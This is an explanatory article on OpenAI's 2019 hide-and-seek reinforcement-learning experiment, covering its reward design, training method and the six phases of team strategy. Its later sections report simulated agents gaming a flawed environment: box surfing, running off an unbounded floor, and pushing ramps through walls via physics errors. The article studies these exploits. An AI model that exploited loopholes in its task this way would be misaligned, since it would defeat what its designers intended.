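# Team tactics that emerged in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment

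## The game, its rewards and how the agents learned

In September 2019, OpenAI published an experiment in which agents, or computer-controlled players, learned to play hide-and-seek in a three-dimensional physics simulation. One team, the hiders, had to stay out of sight, and the other, the seekers, had to keep a hider in view. Nobody programmed tactics into either team, but over hundreds of millions of games the agents went through six phases of strategy, from running and chasing to building shelters, climbing ramps and riding on boxes. The paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider, Markov and colleagues, 2019), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020.

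The experiment tested whether competition between learning agents, together with an ordinary learning algorithm run at large scale, is enough to produce tool use that isn't directly rewarded. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* notes that in most earlier work on tools, using the tool was itself the goal. Here agents scored points only for hiding and finding, so using a box or a ramp improved their score only if it helped them do one of those.

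### The arena and what an agent can do in it

Each game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers, among three to nine boxes (one to nine in one caption in the paper's appendix) and two ramps. The simulation generates fixed rooms and walls at random, so a hider has to learn behaviour that works in unfamiliar layouts rather than memorise one good corner.

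An agent can move and turn, grab a box or ramp to bring it along, and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so a team can stop its opponents from moving an object for as long as it likes.

For the first 96 steps, 40 per cent of the episode, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. This preparation phase gives the hiders time to run or rearrange the arena. Scoring then takes place at each of the remaining 144 steps. Quanta Magazine's account of the rules, probably the most widely read, differs from the paper in a few places. According to Quanta, agents can push walls, only hiders can lock objects, and the seekers lose their point if they have found nobody by the end of the round. The paper is more reliable on all of these points, and under its rules both teams can lock objects.

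An agent can observe only the boxes, ramps and other agents that are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and not hidden behind a wall. The simulation supplies the state of each visible object as numbers, so the agent does not have to recognise objects in an image. *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report that revisits the game with pretrained agents looking at rendered images, stresses this difference. It also stresses that the 2019 agents began with random weights, meaning that their neural networks contained no prior knowledge of objects or space.

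### The reward

At each scored step, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Every seeker receives the opposite reward. An agent that strays outside a square 18 metres on a side receives −10, which keeps the agents from leaving.

Leave that penalty aside for a moment. If the hiders are all out of sight for *h* of the 144 scored steps, each hider's total for the episode is

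*h* − (144 − *h*) = 2*h* − 144.

The total runs from −144, when at least one hider is in view at every step, to +144, when none ever is. A total of zero means that all the hiders were hidden for 72 steps and at least one was in view for the other 72. The paper's main chart of reward over training runs only from −50 to 50. If these are totals per episode, the limits correspond to 47 and 97 fully hidden steps, or about a third and two thirds of the 144 scored steps. So on average, neither side came close to winning every step, even just after it had found a new tactic.

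The game is zero-sum between the teams if each team is counted as having a single score, so one side gains what the other loses. Individual rewards may not add up to zero, as when three hiders each get +1 and one seeker gets −1. The boundary penalty is not zero-sum even between teams, because an agent that leaves the play area loses ten points and no opponent gains them.

Every member of a team receives the same reward. A hider who spends the preparation phase dragging boxes into place gets exactly as much as one who stands in the corner. Individual effort earns no extra reward, but hiders also have no incentive to betray each other, because none of them gains when a team-mate is found. Any conclusion about cooperation has to take into account that the designers gave team members this common interest from the first step of training, so it did not have to emerge.

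The two teams receive opposite rewards, but their tasks differ because the seekers need to see only one hider to be rewarded at a given step. If each hider independently stays out of sight with probability 0.9, all *n* hiders are hidden with probability 0.9ⁿ, and the hiders' expected reward per step is 2 × 0.9ⁿ − 1.

| Hiders | Chance that all are hidden | Expected hider reward per step | Over 144 steps | Concealment each hider needs to keep the reward at 0.80 |
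|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 115 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 89 | 0.949 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 66 | 0.965 |

Each hider in the bottom row hides as well as the single hider in the top row, yet the reward is more than 40 per cent lower. To restore the original reward, each of the three would have to cut its exposure from 10 per cent of the time to about 3.5. The reward falls further if one hider is worse than the others. If two hiders stay hidden with probability 0.9 and the third with probability 0.5, the expected reward is −0.19, because the other two gain nothing by staying hidden at any step when one hider is in plain view.

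The opposite holds for seekers, because one sighting by any seeker earns the whole team its point, and a second seeker who sees the same hider adds nothing. Extra seekers still help by adding lines of sight. Suppose now that each seeker has a 0.9 chance of missing each hider. Three against three makes nine such pairs, and if these were independent, all the hiders would stay unseen only 39 per cent of the time. Their expected reward would then be −0.23, compared with 0.80 for one against one.

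Treating the hiders as independent is a simplification, because hiders who crouch behind the same barrier are mostly hidden together or seen together. If they always shared the same fate, the expected reward would stay at 0.80 for any number of hiders. So the arithmetic alone gives a team of hiders some reason to prefer one good shelter to three separate ones. Baker and colleagues report the same general trend as the calculation, with hider reward falling as the number of hiders rises, and they give the same explanation, that all of the hiders have to stay hidden.

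In economics, *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a similar contest, in which a defender must hold every front while an attacker needs to win only one. With enough fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero even if the defender has an advantage at each of them, and in equilibrium the defender sometimes gives up without a fight. Giving up makes sense in the model because effort lowers the defender's payoff, but hiders lose no points for running or carrying objects, so they gain nothing by surrendering. Unlike the model's defender, hiders also have 96 free steps in which to reduce the number of places they must defend.

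### Policy and value function

The agents learned all of this by reinforcement learning. An agent acts, the environment returns a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy so that actions which led to higher reward become more likely. The policy is the learned rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. In hide-and-seek, it is a neural network with a memory of earlier steps in the episode. The network produces probabilities, from which the simulation draws each action, so an agent may respond differently to the same situation. New behaviour starts with this randomness. For example, a hider has to push a box into a doorway more or less by accident before training can make that action more likely.

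Training does not aim at the reward of the current step alone. It aims at the discounted return,

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …,

where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number slightly below one, so that distant rewards count a little less than near ones.

It is hard to work out which actions led to a reward, because a hider's reward also depends on what up to five other agents did, and no action in the preparation phase is rewarded at the time. A second network, called the value function or critic, helps by predicting the future return from the present situation. Suppose it predicts +20 for the rest of an episode. If the hiders go on to collect +40, the actions in between turned out better than expected and the algorithm makes them more probable, whereas if they collect +5, it makes them less probable. The value function also provides earlier feedback. When a hider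 blocks a doorway at step 50, no reward can arrive before step 97, but a well-trained value function raises its prediction immediately, and the algorithm counts that rise in favour of the action.

OpenAI trained the agents with Proximal Policy Optimization, an algorithm that limits how far any one update can change the policy. It had used the same algorithms and training infrastructure for OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, and Dactyl, its robot hand. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods here". He seems right about the algorithm, but this does not count against the experiment, which depended on the method being ordinary. If a learning rule designed for tool use had produced the agents' tool use, competition would have had little to do with it.

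Each agent's policy uses only that agent's own observations and memory. During training, the value function, or critic, receives the state of the whole arena, including a seeker that a hider cannot see behind a wall. Researchers call this arrangement centralized training for decentralized execution, and according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) it is the most common approach in multi-agent reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the critic plays no part once the agents act, so the policies never come to rely on information they will not have. Giving the critic the full state makes corrections during training better informed. If its input shows that a seeker is about to come round the corner, training does not attribute the resulting sighting to whatever the hider did a moment before. The critic still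 shapes what the policies become, and Baker and colleagues ran separate tests of how much the agents' progress depended on giving it the full state.

All the agents, both hiders and seekers, share one set of policy parameters. Each agent's observation includes its role, and the network learns to behave differently in each role. Team-mates therefore use the same policy, but each looks from its own position, remembers its own past and picks its own action. None of the three kinds of action sends a message, so a hider can find out what its team-mate is doing only by looking. When Baker and colleagues gave the agents separate parameters, training still passed through all six phases but needed more experience. This is plausibly because a shared network has to learn how to push a ramp only once and can then use the skill on either side.

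### Self-play and the autocurriculum

Since the same policy controls both teams, every improvement on one side makes the game harder for the other. This is self-play, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Earlier game-playing programs also learned this way, including Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program at IBM and, later, DeepMind's AlphaGo. Self-play is useful because the opponent is always about the right strength. Beginners who can barely move face other beginners, and by the time the seekers are competent, the hiders have had just as much practice.

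The word "autocurricula" in the paper's title comes from Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, a DeepMind manifesto published six months before the hide-and-seek paper. They begin with a person alone at a Go board, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and whoever has found it has nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the same board yields a game that has occupied people for millennia. Leibo and colleagues think much research on artificial agents is stuck at the one-player stage. They use the term "problem problem" for the difficulty that an agent can become only as clever as its environment requires, while building ever harder environments by hand is slow.

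Leibo and colleagues' solution is to let the agents set the problems for one another. They define an autocurriculum as a "self-generated sequence of challenges" that arises when several adapting units adapt to one another. A challenge is a change in how well one policy does relative to the alternatives. Suppose that in a two-player zero-sum game, player one has learned its best response, the strategy that does best against player two's current play. If player two then changes its play so that this strategy is no longer the best response, player one has something to learn again. Once player one has learned it, player two is in the same position. Each player meets new situations just by trying to score against a changing opponent, without deliberately exploring. Leibo and colleagues call this process "exploration by exploitation".

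Some recent work uses the word "autocurriculum" more loosely. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), a vision-language model watches recordings of the agents and recommends which task they should train on next. Hide-and-seek has no such supervisor, human or artificial. The rules stay fixed throughout training, and each team's task changes only because the other team's behavior changes.

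An autocurriculum does not necessarily lead to lasting improvement. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy loses to another, so learners can keep adapting for ever without getting better. The same can happen in more complex games if a policy forgets how to beat earlier opponents as it learns to beat the current one. The usual precaution is to keep some old opponents in training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI's Dota 2 agents played 80 per cent of their training games against the latest version of the policy and 20 per cent against earlier ones, to prevent "strategy collapse". The hide-and-seek agents played only against the current policy, so nothing in the training method guaranteed that new challenges would build on earlier ones instead of repeating them.

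## From running to forts to ramps: the first four phases

The hide-and-seek agents went through four distinct phases in roughly their first 110 million episodes. First the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. Then the hiders built forts, the seekers used ramps to get into the forts, and the hiders put the ramps out of reach. None of these phases was a return to an earlier one, though learners in a competitive game can repeat the same tactics in a cycle, as players of rock-paper-scissors do. According to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, each tactic put a new pressure on the other team. If that is right, each new tactic should have been worth little or nothing until the other team had learned the one before it.

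### Running and chasing

At first the agents move at random. Seekers then learn to turn towards hiders and follow them, because they score for every step they keep a hider in view. Hiders that keep wandering lose steadily, so hiders learn to run away and put walls or loose boxes between themselves and the seekers. Besides its forward view, each agent has 30 range sensors spaced evenly around its body, so a fleeing hider has some information about walls it isn't facing.

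The World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019), a reprinted TechCrunch article, describes the hiders as running first and the seekers as developing their pursuit in response. The paper treats the two as a single phase. The order hardly matters, since the hiders' running and the seekers' skilful chasing each make the other more useful.

Running makes poor use of the 96-step preparation phase. It gives hiders only a head start, and they can't count on outpacing the seekers afterwards because both teams have the same kinds of action.

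### Fort building

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders begin to spend the preparation phase building forts. They push boxes together or against existing walls, lock them in place and stay inside.

At each step, an agent can move, grab and lock at the same time. Grabbing binds it to the closest object if that object is in front of it and within a small radius, and the hold lasts as long as the agent keeps grabbing. To place one piece of a fort, a hider has to face a box at close range, grab it, drag it to the right spot and lock it there. It repeats this with the next box, and it must be inside when the last gap closes. The hiders can observe how much preparation time remains. At least three boxes in each arena are elongated, which presumably helps because a long box covers a gap that might otherwise take two square ones.

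In the fort-building episode that Baker and colleagues trace, the hiders make a shelter out of three boxes during the preparation phase and hide inside it. The seekers do not get past the boxes for the rest of the episode. Chasing no longer works because the hiders stay in place and the boxes block every line of sight. The hiders have to lock the boxes, since a seeker could drag an unlocked one away.

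A fort was probably somewhat useful from the first episode, before the seekers could chase, because even a seeker that wanders at random will sometimes look at an exposed hider. Skilled pursuit makes a fort much more useful, but this phase depends less on the other team's progress than the next two do.

The fort has no roof. The boxes are too high to climb from the ground, as Quanta Magazine notes, but at this stage the hiders leave the two ramps in the arena for anyone to use.

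### Ramp use

The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to use ramps to get over the forts, far longer than the hiders had taken to discover forts. Baker and colleagues call tool use a difficult exploration problem, because only a very specific set of actions leads to more reward. A seeker has to find a ramp, grab it, drag it to the fort, leave it with the high end against the barrier, go round to the low end, climb and jump. If it does everything except jump, it sees no hider and gets the same score as if it had stood still.

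During the preparation phase, the hiders make a fort by closing off a space with two boxes and an existing wall. When the seekers can move, one of them drags a ramp to the fort, climbs it and drops in among the hiders. Enclosed by their own barrier, the hiders have very little room to get out of the seeker's sight.

The sooner a seeker gets into the fort, the more the seekers score. Suppose the seeker needs *k* of the 144 scored steps to get in, and keeps a hider in view from then on. The hiders' total for the episode is then 2*k* − 144. If the attack takes 50 steps, the hiders finish on −44, whereas an unbroken fort would have given them +144. An attack that takes 72 steps earns the seekers only a draw. The seekers can therefore still gain a lot from practice after the first lucky entry, and each improvement lowers the score hiders can expect if they leave a ramp unguarded.

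Ramp use depends on forts more strictly than forts depend on chasing. While the hiders are running in the open, a seeker that stops to drag a ramp loses time it could spend following them. A ramp might occasionally give a seeker a better view over a wall, but the long sequence of moving it to a shelter and jumping in is useless until the hiders have built one.

### Ramp defence

The hiders responded about 10 million episodes later. In the traced example, they drag the ramps away during the preparation phase and lock them, then build their fort at a safe distance from them. When the preparation phase ends, the seekers cannot get in. The hiders usually leave the ramps at the edge of the play area.

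The hiders have to move the ramps away from the fort and lock them. Seekers can climb a locked ramp, so one left beside the fort would still let them in, and they could bring back an unlocked ramp from far away. Doing both prevents this but takes preparation time that the hiders could have spent on the fort. Teams often had to split these jobs between their members.

That price explains why the hiders had no reason to lock ramps earlier. Let *p* be the probability that the seekers get into the fort when the ramps are free, *L* the reward the hiders lose when that happens, and *c* the average reward they give up by spending time on the ramps. Locking the ramps pays only if

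*pL* > *c*.

Take *L* = 188, the difference between +144 and −44 in the example above. Suppose that dealing with the ramps leaves the fort unfinished in one episode out of twenty, and that an unfinished fort costs the hiders the same 188 points. Then *c* = 9.4, and locking the ramps pays only when the seekers would otherwise get in more than 5 per cent of the time. (This assumes that the defence always works once the hiders have carried it out.)

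| Chance that seekers get in by a free ramp | Hiders' average total if they ignore the ramps | If they lock the ramps first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 144.0 | 134.6 |
| 5% | 134.6 | 134.6 |
| 20% | 106.4 | 134.6 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 134.6 |

During the fort-building phase, *p* is close to zero, so hiders who lock ramps do slightly worse than hiders who ignore them. Even if locking a ramp took no time, it would earn no extra reward, so if a hider locked one by accident, training would not make the action more likely. Once the seekers learn to climb ramps, the same accident determines whether the hiders win the episode.

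Ramp use is plainly harder to discover than running, so it might have come later whatever the other team did. Difficulty is a much less convincing explanation for the timing of ramp defence. Hiders had been dragging and locking boxes for some 75 million episodes, and dragging and locking a ramp takes the same actions. They had most of the necessary skill, yet ramp defence became their strategy only after the seekers began using ramps, and then it came quickly. The policy that both teams share had also just learned to handle ramps in the seekers' role, which may have helped the hiders learn ramp defence faster.

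The order of events is still only indirect evidence. A more direct test would be to stop the seekers' learning before they discover ramps, train the hiders for another 100 million episodes, and check whether the hiders ever start putting ramps away. The calculation above implies they would not.

It also suggests that the agents could lose this progress. If the hiders always lock the ramps, the seekers get no practice at carrying them to forts and might forget how. Locking the ramps would then no longer help the hiders, and they might stop doing it. Training included a small safeguard against this. Leroy's lecture slides, *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020), report a 5 per cent chance of using a past version of the policy, to make the agents more robust. Hiders could therefore still occasionally face seekers from the ramp-use phase, who could take advantage of any ramps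 left unlocked.

### How the researchers detected the phases

The reward curve is a poor guide to how these tactics develop, because reward measures how one team does against the other and both are changing. Suppose the hiders average zero at 90 million episodes and zero again at 120 million. Perhaps neither team learned anything in between, or perhaps the seekers learned to use ramps and the hiders learned to lock them, and the two gains cancelled out. In its post on the experiment, OpenAI calls reward ambiguous as a sign of whether the agents are improving evenly or have stagnated.

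Learning a new skill does not always raise a team's reward. In the paper's example, from the end of training, the hiders' reward keeps falling even after they discover their last tactic, surf defence, probably because small teams often run out of time to carry it out.

Ratings such as Elo and TrueSkill estimate a player's strength from its results against others. They can show that a later policy beats an earlier one, but not whether it wins through a new tactic or better execution of an old one. Because the phases are a claim about new tactics, ratings alone can't establish them.

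Baker and colleagues therefore tracked what happened to the objects, plotting eight curves over training. Four show the greatest distance moved by any box and by any ramp, each measured over the whole game and over the preparation phase alone. The other four show how many boxes and how many ramps were locked at the end of the game and at the end of the preparation phase.

These simple numbers are useful because they are measured for both the preparation phase and the whole game. Only hiders can move or lock objects before the seekers are free. When hiders learn to build forts, boxes travel clearly farther during preparation and more of them end up locked. When seekers learn to use ramps, the ramps move more in the main part of the game. If hiders then learn to defend against ramps, the ramps should move and become locked during preparation, before any seeker can reach them.

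The curves are good for dating a change in behaviour, but someone has to watch the agents play to find out what the change was, so the traced episodes and videos matter as evidence alongside the graphs. The movement figures take the maximum over all objects, so an episode in which the hiders drag one box ten metres looks the same as one in which they drag five boxes that far. The figures also record distance without direction, as OpenAI points out. A seeker dragging a ramp towards a fort can produce the same number as a hider dragging one to the edge of the arena. The count of locked objects at the end of a game doesn't show which team locked them.

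In a variant of the game, Baker and colleagues placed five food pellets near the centre of the arena. Hiders could eat only after the preparation phase, when they were close to the food and could see it, and only while every hider was out of the seekers' sight. Each pellet could give the hiders a shared reward of +1 per step. The agents went through the same four phases, and the amount eaten was another indicator of them. It fell as the seekers learned to chase, rose as the hiders learned to build forts, levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again with ramp defence. Food is not a fully independent measure, since hiders can eat only while they are winning at hide-and-seek. But to eat, they also had to build in a particular place, and they learned to put their forts around the food.

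The episode counts are approximate. The paper's text puts ramp use at about 100 million episodes in total and ramp defence at about 110 million. Its charts comparing different versions of the method show the standard critic reaching ramp use after 76.6 million episodes and the standard network reaching ramp defence after 132.3 million. These two figures come from separate comparisons, so the difference between them doesn't measure how long ramp defence took to emerge, but they suggest that the 10-million-episode gap in the text could be well off. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* dates ramp use to 75 million games and ramp defence to around 85 million, apparently because it mistook the 75 million additional episodes for a running total.

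### Ramps that nobody can lock

The hiders did take the ramp into their fort, as Engadget says, but that example comes from the quadrant environment, a simpler version of the game that Baker and colleagues used for illustration. It has one room, fixed in the lower right corner, with one or two doors whose positions vary between episodes. Two hiders start anywhere, two seekers start outside the room, and two cubic boxes start inside it. The single ramp starts either inside or outside. Agents can lock the boxes but not the ramp.

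The first three phases closely resemble those of the main game. At first, the hiders run and the seekers chase them. The hiders then learn to push the boxes into the doorways and lock them there, which turns the room into a fort. The seekers respond by learning to drag the ramp to the outside of the room's wall and use it to jump in. In the traced episode, both seekers use the same ramp to get over the wall.

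The hiders respond by learning to steal the ramp. During the preparation phase, a hider goes out, grabs the ramp and pulls it into the room, and then the hiders block the doors. Blocking the doors first would shut the ramp out. Locking the ramp at the far side of the arena would not work, because the seekers would just fetch it, and pushing it out of the environment would lose the hiders reward. When the ramp starts inside the room, blocking the doors is already enough, so the hiders are only under pressure to learn the new step in episodes where it starts outside.

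The quadrant environment supports the claim about pressure. The designers removed the hiders' ability to lock ramps, which ramp defence in the main game relies on, but the hiders still developed a ramp defence at the same point in the sequence, by other means. A general habit of locking things could not explain this result. In both versions, the hiders faced seekers who could climb into the shelter.

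In their report *OpenAI*, computer-science students Ortega and Rodríguez (2019) give episode ranges for the quadrant environment. The table shows these ranges beside the counts for the main game from the paper's text.

| Tactic | Main game, episodes before it appears | Quadrant environment, episodes before it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Fort building or door blocking | about 25 million | 2.69 million |
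| Ramp use | about 100 million | 8.62 million |
| Ramp defence | about 110 million | 14.5 million |

The seekers needed about 13 times as many episodes to get from forts to ramps in the main game as in the quadrant environment, while the hiders' response took less than twice as many. The layouts may explain the difference. In the quadrant environment the shelter is always the same room, so a seeker that has found a good place for the ramp can reuse it in the next episode. In the main game the fort can be anywhere and any shape, so the seeker has to learn a skill that works for all of them. Getting rid of a ramp is easier for the hiders because almost any distant spot will do. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the main game's dates are rough.

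Ortega and Rodríguez also describe the reward swinging from one team to the other with each discovery, towards the seekers when they learn to chase and sharply towards the hiders when they learn to block the doors. They write that the game gets stuck after ramp defence. Their last range ends at 43.4 million episodes, nearly 29 million after ramp defence began, and no further tactic appears. The seekers have nothing left to use, because the ramp is inside the room and the boxes are either locked in the doorways or behind them. In the main game, hiders who had locked away both ramps still left spare boxes loose in the arena, and the seekers eventually used those for box surfing.

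## Box surfing and other unintended uses of the simulated physics

After about 380 million episodes ("almost 390 million" by Quanta Magazine's count), the seekers started getting into the forts again by standing on a box and riding it across the floor, a tactic the researchers called box surfing. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last phase, because the seekers seemed to have no other tool once the hiders had locked the ramps away. Box surfing came about 270 million episodes after ramp defence, more than twice as long as the first four phases combined.

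### How a seeker rides a box

Baker and colleagues describe an episode in which a single hider locks both ramps and shuts itself into a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. The seeker drags a loose square box next to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp and gets onto the box. It then grabs the box again and pushes itself towards the fort, and the box slides along underneath. The seeker jumps in when it reaches the edge of the fort.

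The seeker needs the ramp because the boxes are too high to climb from the floor. Its movement action applies only horizontal forces and a twist for turning, so it gains height only when a surface pushes it up. Earlier it would have brought the ramp to the fort, but it can only climb a locked ramp, not move it, so it brings the box to the ramp instead.

Box surfing is possible because an agent can grab the box it is standing on, and its movement action applies a force to its own body even when it is not touching the ground.

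A person could not glide along like this. Someone who stands on a crate and tries to walk it forward pushes back on the crate exactly as hard as the crate pushes them forward. For person and crate together the two forces cancel. In the simulation, the force on the agent comes from outside and nothing takes the opposite push. If *F* is that force, *m* the agent's mass, *M* the box's mass, μ the friction coefficient between box and floor, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, agent and box speed up together at

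*a* = *F*/(*m* + *M*) − μ*g*,

provided that *F* is large enough to overcome friction. An agent that stands on the floor and drags the same box obeys the same equation, if its own friction with the floor is the same as the box's. So riding need not be any slower than dragging.

By this time the seekers could already drag boxes and climb ramps. As with ramp use, the hard part was doing everything in the right order before receiving any reward. But even a slow attack improves the seekers' score. If it takes 100 of the 144 scored steps and the seeker then keeps a hider in view, the seekers finish on −56 instead of −144. They may also start scoring before the jump, because a seeker on a moving box can look over walls, according to Quanta Magazine.

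Baker and colleagues report that boxes moved only slightly farther in the main part of the game once the new tactic emerged, so the evidence for this phase comes mostly from watching the agents play.

### Surf defence

The hiders responded by locking the spare boxes as well as the ramps before the seekers could move. Quanta Magazine dates this to 458 million episodes. Seekers can't ride a locked box. In the traced episode, the hiders lock all the ramps and boxes and build a fort from three of the boxes, and the seekers do not get in. Hiders can still build with a box they locked early, since they can undo their own team's locks. The switch to locking spare boxes is easier to see in the measurements, because the number of boxes locked by the end of the preparation phase rises.

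Baker and colleagues think the game probably has no seventh phase. They had wrongly expected the fourth phase, ramp defence, to be the last, but this guess has better grounds. Ramp defence left loose boxes in the arena, whereas a complete surf defence leaves the seekers with no object they can move.

Small teams often run out of time for this, which is probably why the hiders' average reward kept falling. The table shows a team's combined preparation time divided by the number of boxes and ramps.

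| Boxes in the arena (plus two ramps) | Steps per object, one hider | Two hiders | Three hiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 38 | 58 |
| 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 9 | 9 | 17 | 26 |

A lone hider among nine boxes has about nine steps to reach and lock each object, and it also has to drag some of them into a fort. If it leaves even one box unlocked, a seeker can use that box to surf into the fort. In an arena with three boxes, a hider that uses all three in its fort leaves the seekers nothing to surf on.

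The average covers games with one, two and three hiders, so it could fall even while the larger teams were gaining from the new defence. The seekers may also have been getting better at surfing during the same period. Separate reward curves for each team size would help distinguish these explanations.

### Running away for ever

Box surfing stayed in the game, but the designers stopped an exploit that the hiders had found in earlier versions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their developers, reports that the first arenas had no outer boundary. Hiders learned to grab a piece of wall, hold it between themselves and the seekers, and run backwards away from them. Baker and colleagues describe the same trick with boxes.

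One box is poor cover in a closed arena, where a seeker can go round it, but on an endless floor the seekers are always behind the hider, so a box on that side is enough. Because of the preparation phase, a seeker can run for only 144 of the episode's 240 steps, while a hider can run for all of them. A hider that starts beside a seeker and runs in a straight line therefore stays ahead even if the box slows it to 60 per cent (144/240) of the seeker's speed.

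Accounts differ on how common this was. According to OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, which the technology news site Packt Hub summarised in September 2019, hiders learned to run endlessly "in rare cases" when nothing penalised them for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders "would always win". Both can be true if the trick seldom emerged in training but always worked when it did. OpenAI's account deserves more weight on how often it emerged, because OpenAI ran the experiments. Dharna and colleagues took theirs from OpenAI's post and from Jeff Clune, a co-author of theirs whom OpenAI thanks for feedback on the original work.

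According to Dharna and colleagues, the designers added walls and a penalty for going outside to keep the hiders in the arena. The penalty was probably more than a backup, because Baker and colleagues randomised whether exterior walls were present, so in some arenas it may have been all that kept the hiders in.

The −10 penalty deters hiders from leaving the play area only if it applies at every step. A hider that stays hidden for the whole scored period earns 288 points more than one that is always in view, so leaving would still be well worth a single 10-point penalty. With a penalty at every step, an agent that stays hidden outside the boundary gets −9 per step, which is worse than the −1 it would get in full view inside.

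The penalty stopped hiders from running endlessly across the floor, but they could still use boxes as moving shields. In some simplified arenas without walls, Baker and colleagues found that hiders still ran around behind boxes, and the later phases of strategy never appeared.

### Pushing ramps out and launching off them

Hiders also learned to remove ramps from play by pushing them into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, which sent them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. OpenAI attributed this to the contact physics of MuJoCo, the game's physics engine. A physics engine advances in small time steps and pushes bodies apart when they overlap. If an agent forces a ramp hard into a corner, this correction can presumably leave the ramp on the wrong side of the wall.

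Moving both ramps outside the wall is a better defence for the hiders than locking them, because the seekers then have no ramp to use to get into a fort or climb onto a box. If the hiders had been able to do this reliably in the final version of the game, the last two phases might well never have happened.

The boundary penalty in the main game does not deter hiders from pushing the ramp out of the play area, because the hiders themselves stay inside. In the quadrant environment, Baker and colleagues closed this loophole by giving a negative reward to agents that take an object outside. They leave the broader problem of building environments without such unwanted behaviour to future research.

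According to Packt Hub, seekers could also launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. This is not necessarily an error in the physics, since a real ball that rolls fast up a slope also leaves the top of it. One could check by measuring the height. An agent that meets the ramp at speed *v* and then stops pushing should rise no more than *v*²/2*g*. If it keeps pushing, the work done by that push limits how much higher it can go. Any height beyond this would mean that the simulated contact was adding energy.

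### Three kinds of exploit

Dharna and colleagues divide such cases into flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment. They put hide-and-seek in the second group, though they admit that endless running could belong to either, because the designers changed both the reward and the environment to stop it. The environment flaws in hide-and-seek can be divided further by the type of error in the design or the simulator.

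| Exploit | Team | What made it possible | Kind | What counters it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | Seekers | Agents can push themselves along without touching the ground | Permitted action with an unforeseen use | Hiders lock the boxes |
| Endless running | Hiders | The floor had no edge | Missing boundary | Walls and a penalty for leaving |
| Ramp removal | Hiders | A ramp could pass through the wall at a corner | Error in contact physics | A penalty for taking objects outside, in the quadrant environment |
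| Ramp launching | Seekers | Contact with a ramp and a wall threw the agent upward | Possibly an error in contact physics | No specific rule |

Different exploits need different fixes. A more accurate physics engine would keep ramps inside the walls, but it would not stop agents from running across an endless floor, because doing so breaks no physical law. It would not stop box surfing either.

Box surfing results from the game's movement rule, although Dharna and colleagues call it the exploitation of "a bug in the physics simulator". It is a bug in the broad sense that the designers did not intend it, but the simulator, MuJoCo, worked correctly. When it received a horizontal force on an agent attached to a box, it moved both, as it should have. A perfect simulator with the same movement rule would give the same result. If the designers instead let agents push themselves only while standing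 on the floor or on something they weren't holding, box surfing would disappear without any change to MuJoCo.

Dharna and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation, which attributes surfing to the way agents move, and add in brackets that this mechanism is MuJoCo's. But the people who built the game chose to move agents by a force that works in mid-air. Baker and colleagues make roughly this distinction between the game's design and the physics engine. They give surfing and running away as examples of inaccuracies in the environment's design, and mention inaccuracies of the physics simulation separately. A TechCrunch article reprinted by the World Economic Forum came close to this distinction with the phrase "an unintended feature of the game world".

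Part of the confusion may come from how the agents look. Quanta Magazine describes them as little jelly monsters with wide smiles, and a creature like that would seem to need its feet on the ground to move. The simulation treats each agent as a sphere with a force acting on it, which is closer to a person with a large fan strapped to their back, who could stand on a cart and drive it along.

Whether box surfing counts as a strategy or an unwanted behaviour affects how impressive the six phases are. Baker and colleagues count it as the fifth phase of emergent strategy but also list it among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should avoid. With a stricter movement rule, the game might have ended at ramp defence, where they first expected it to end. Surf defence uses locks as the designers intended, but without surfing the hiders would have had little reason to lock the spare boxes.

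### What an opponent adds

Agents can also find exploits without opponents. In one case collected by Dharna and colleagues, a simulated humanoid robot was learning to walk. The task usually ends an attempt when the robot's torso drops too low. Batra and colleagues removed that cutoff and used an algorithm that searches for many different gaits, including ones that vary in the fraction of the time each foot touches the ground. They had assumed that this fraction could not be zero. The robot fell over at once and learned to propel itself on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly ever touching the ground.

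Competition between the teams affected when an exploit was worth using. The movement rule allowed box surfing from the first episode, but while the hiders left the ramps loose, a seeker could drag one to the fort, which is simpler than fetching a box, climbing onto it and riding back. Once the hiders locked the ramps, surfing was the only remaining way in. The order of events fits this explanation, but surfing is also the longest sequence of actions in the game and might have taken hundreds of millions of episodes to discover anyway. Training seekers against hiders that never lock ramps would show which explanation is right.

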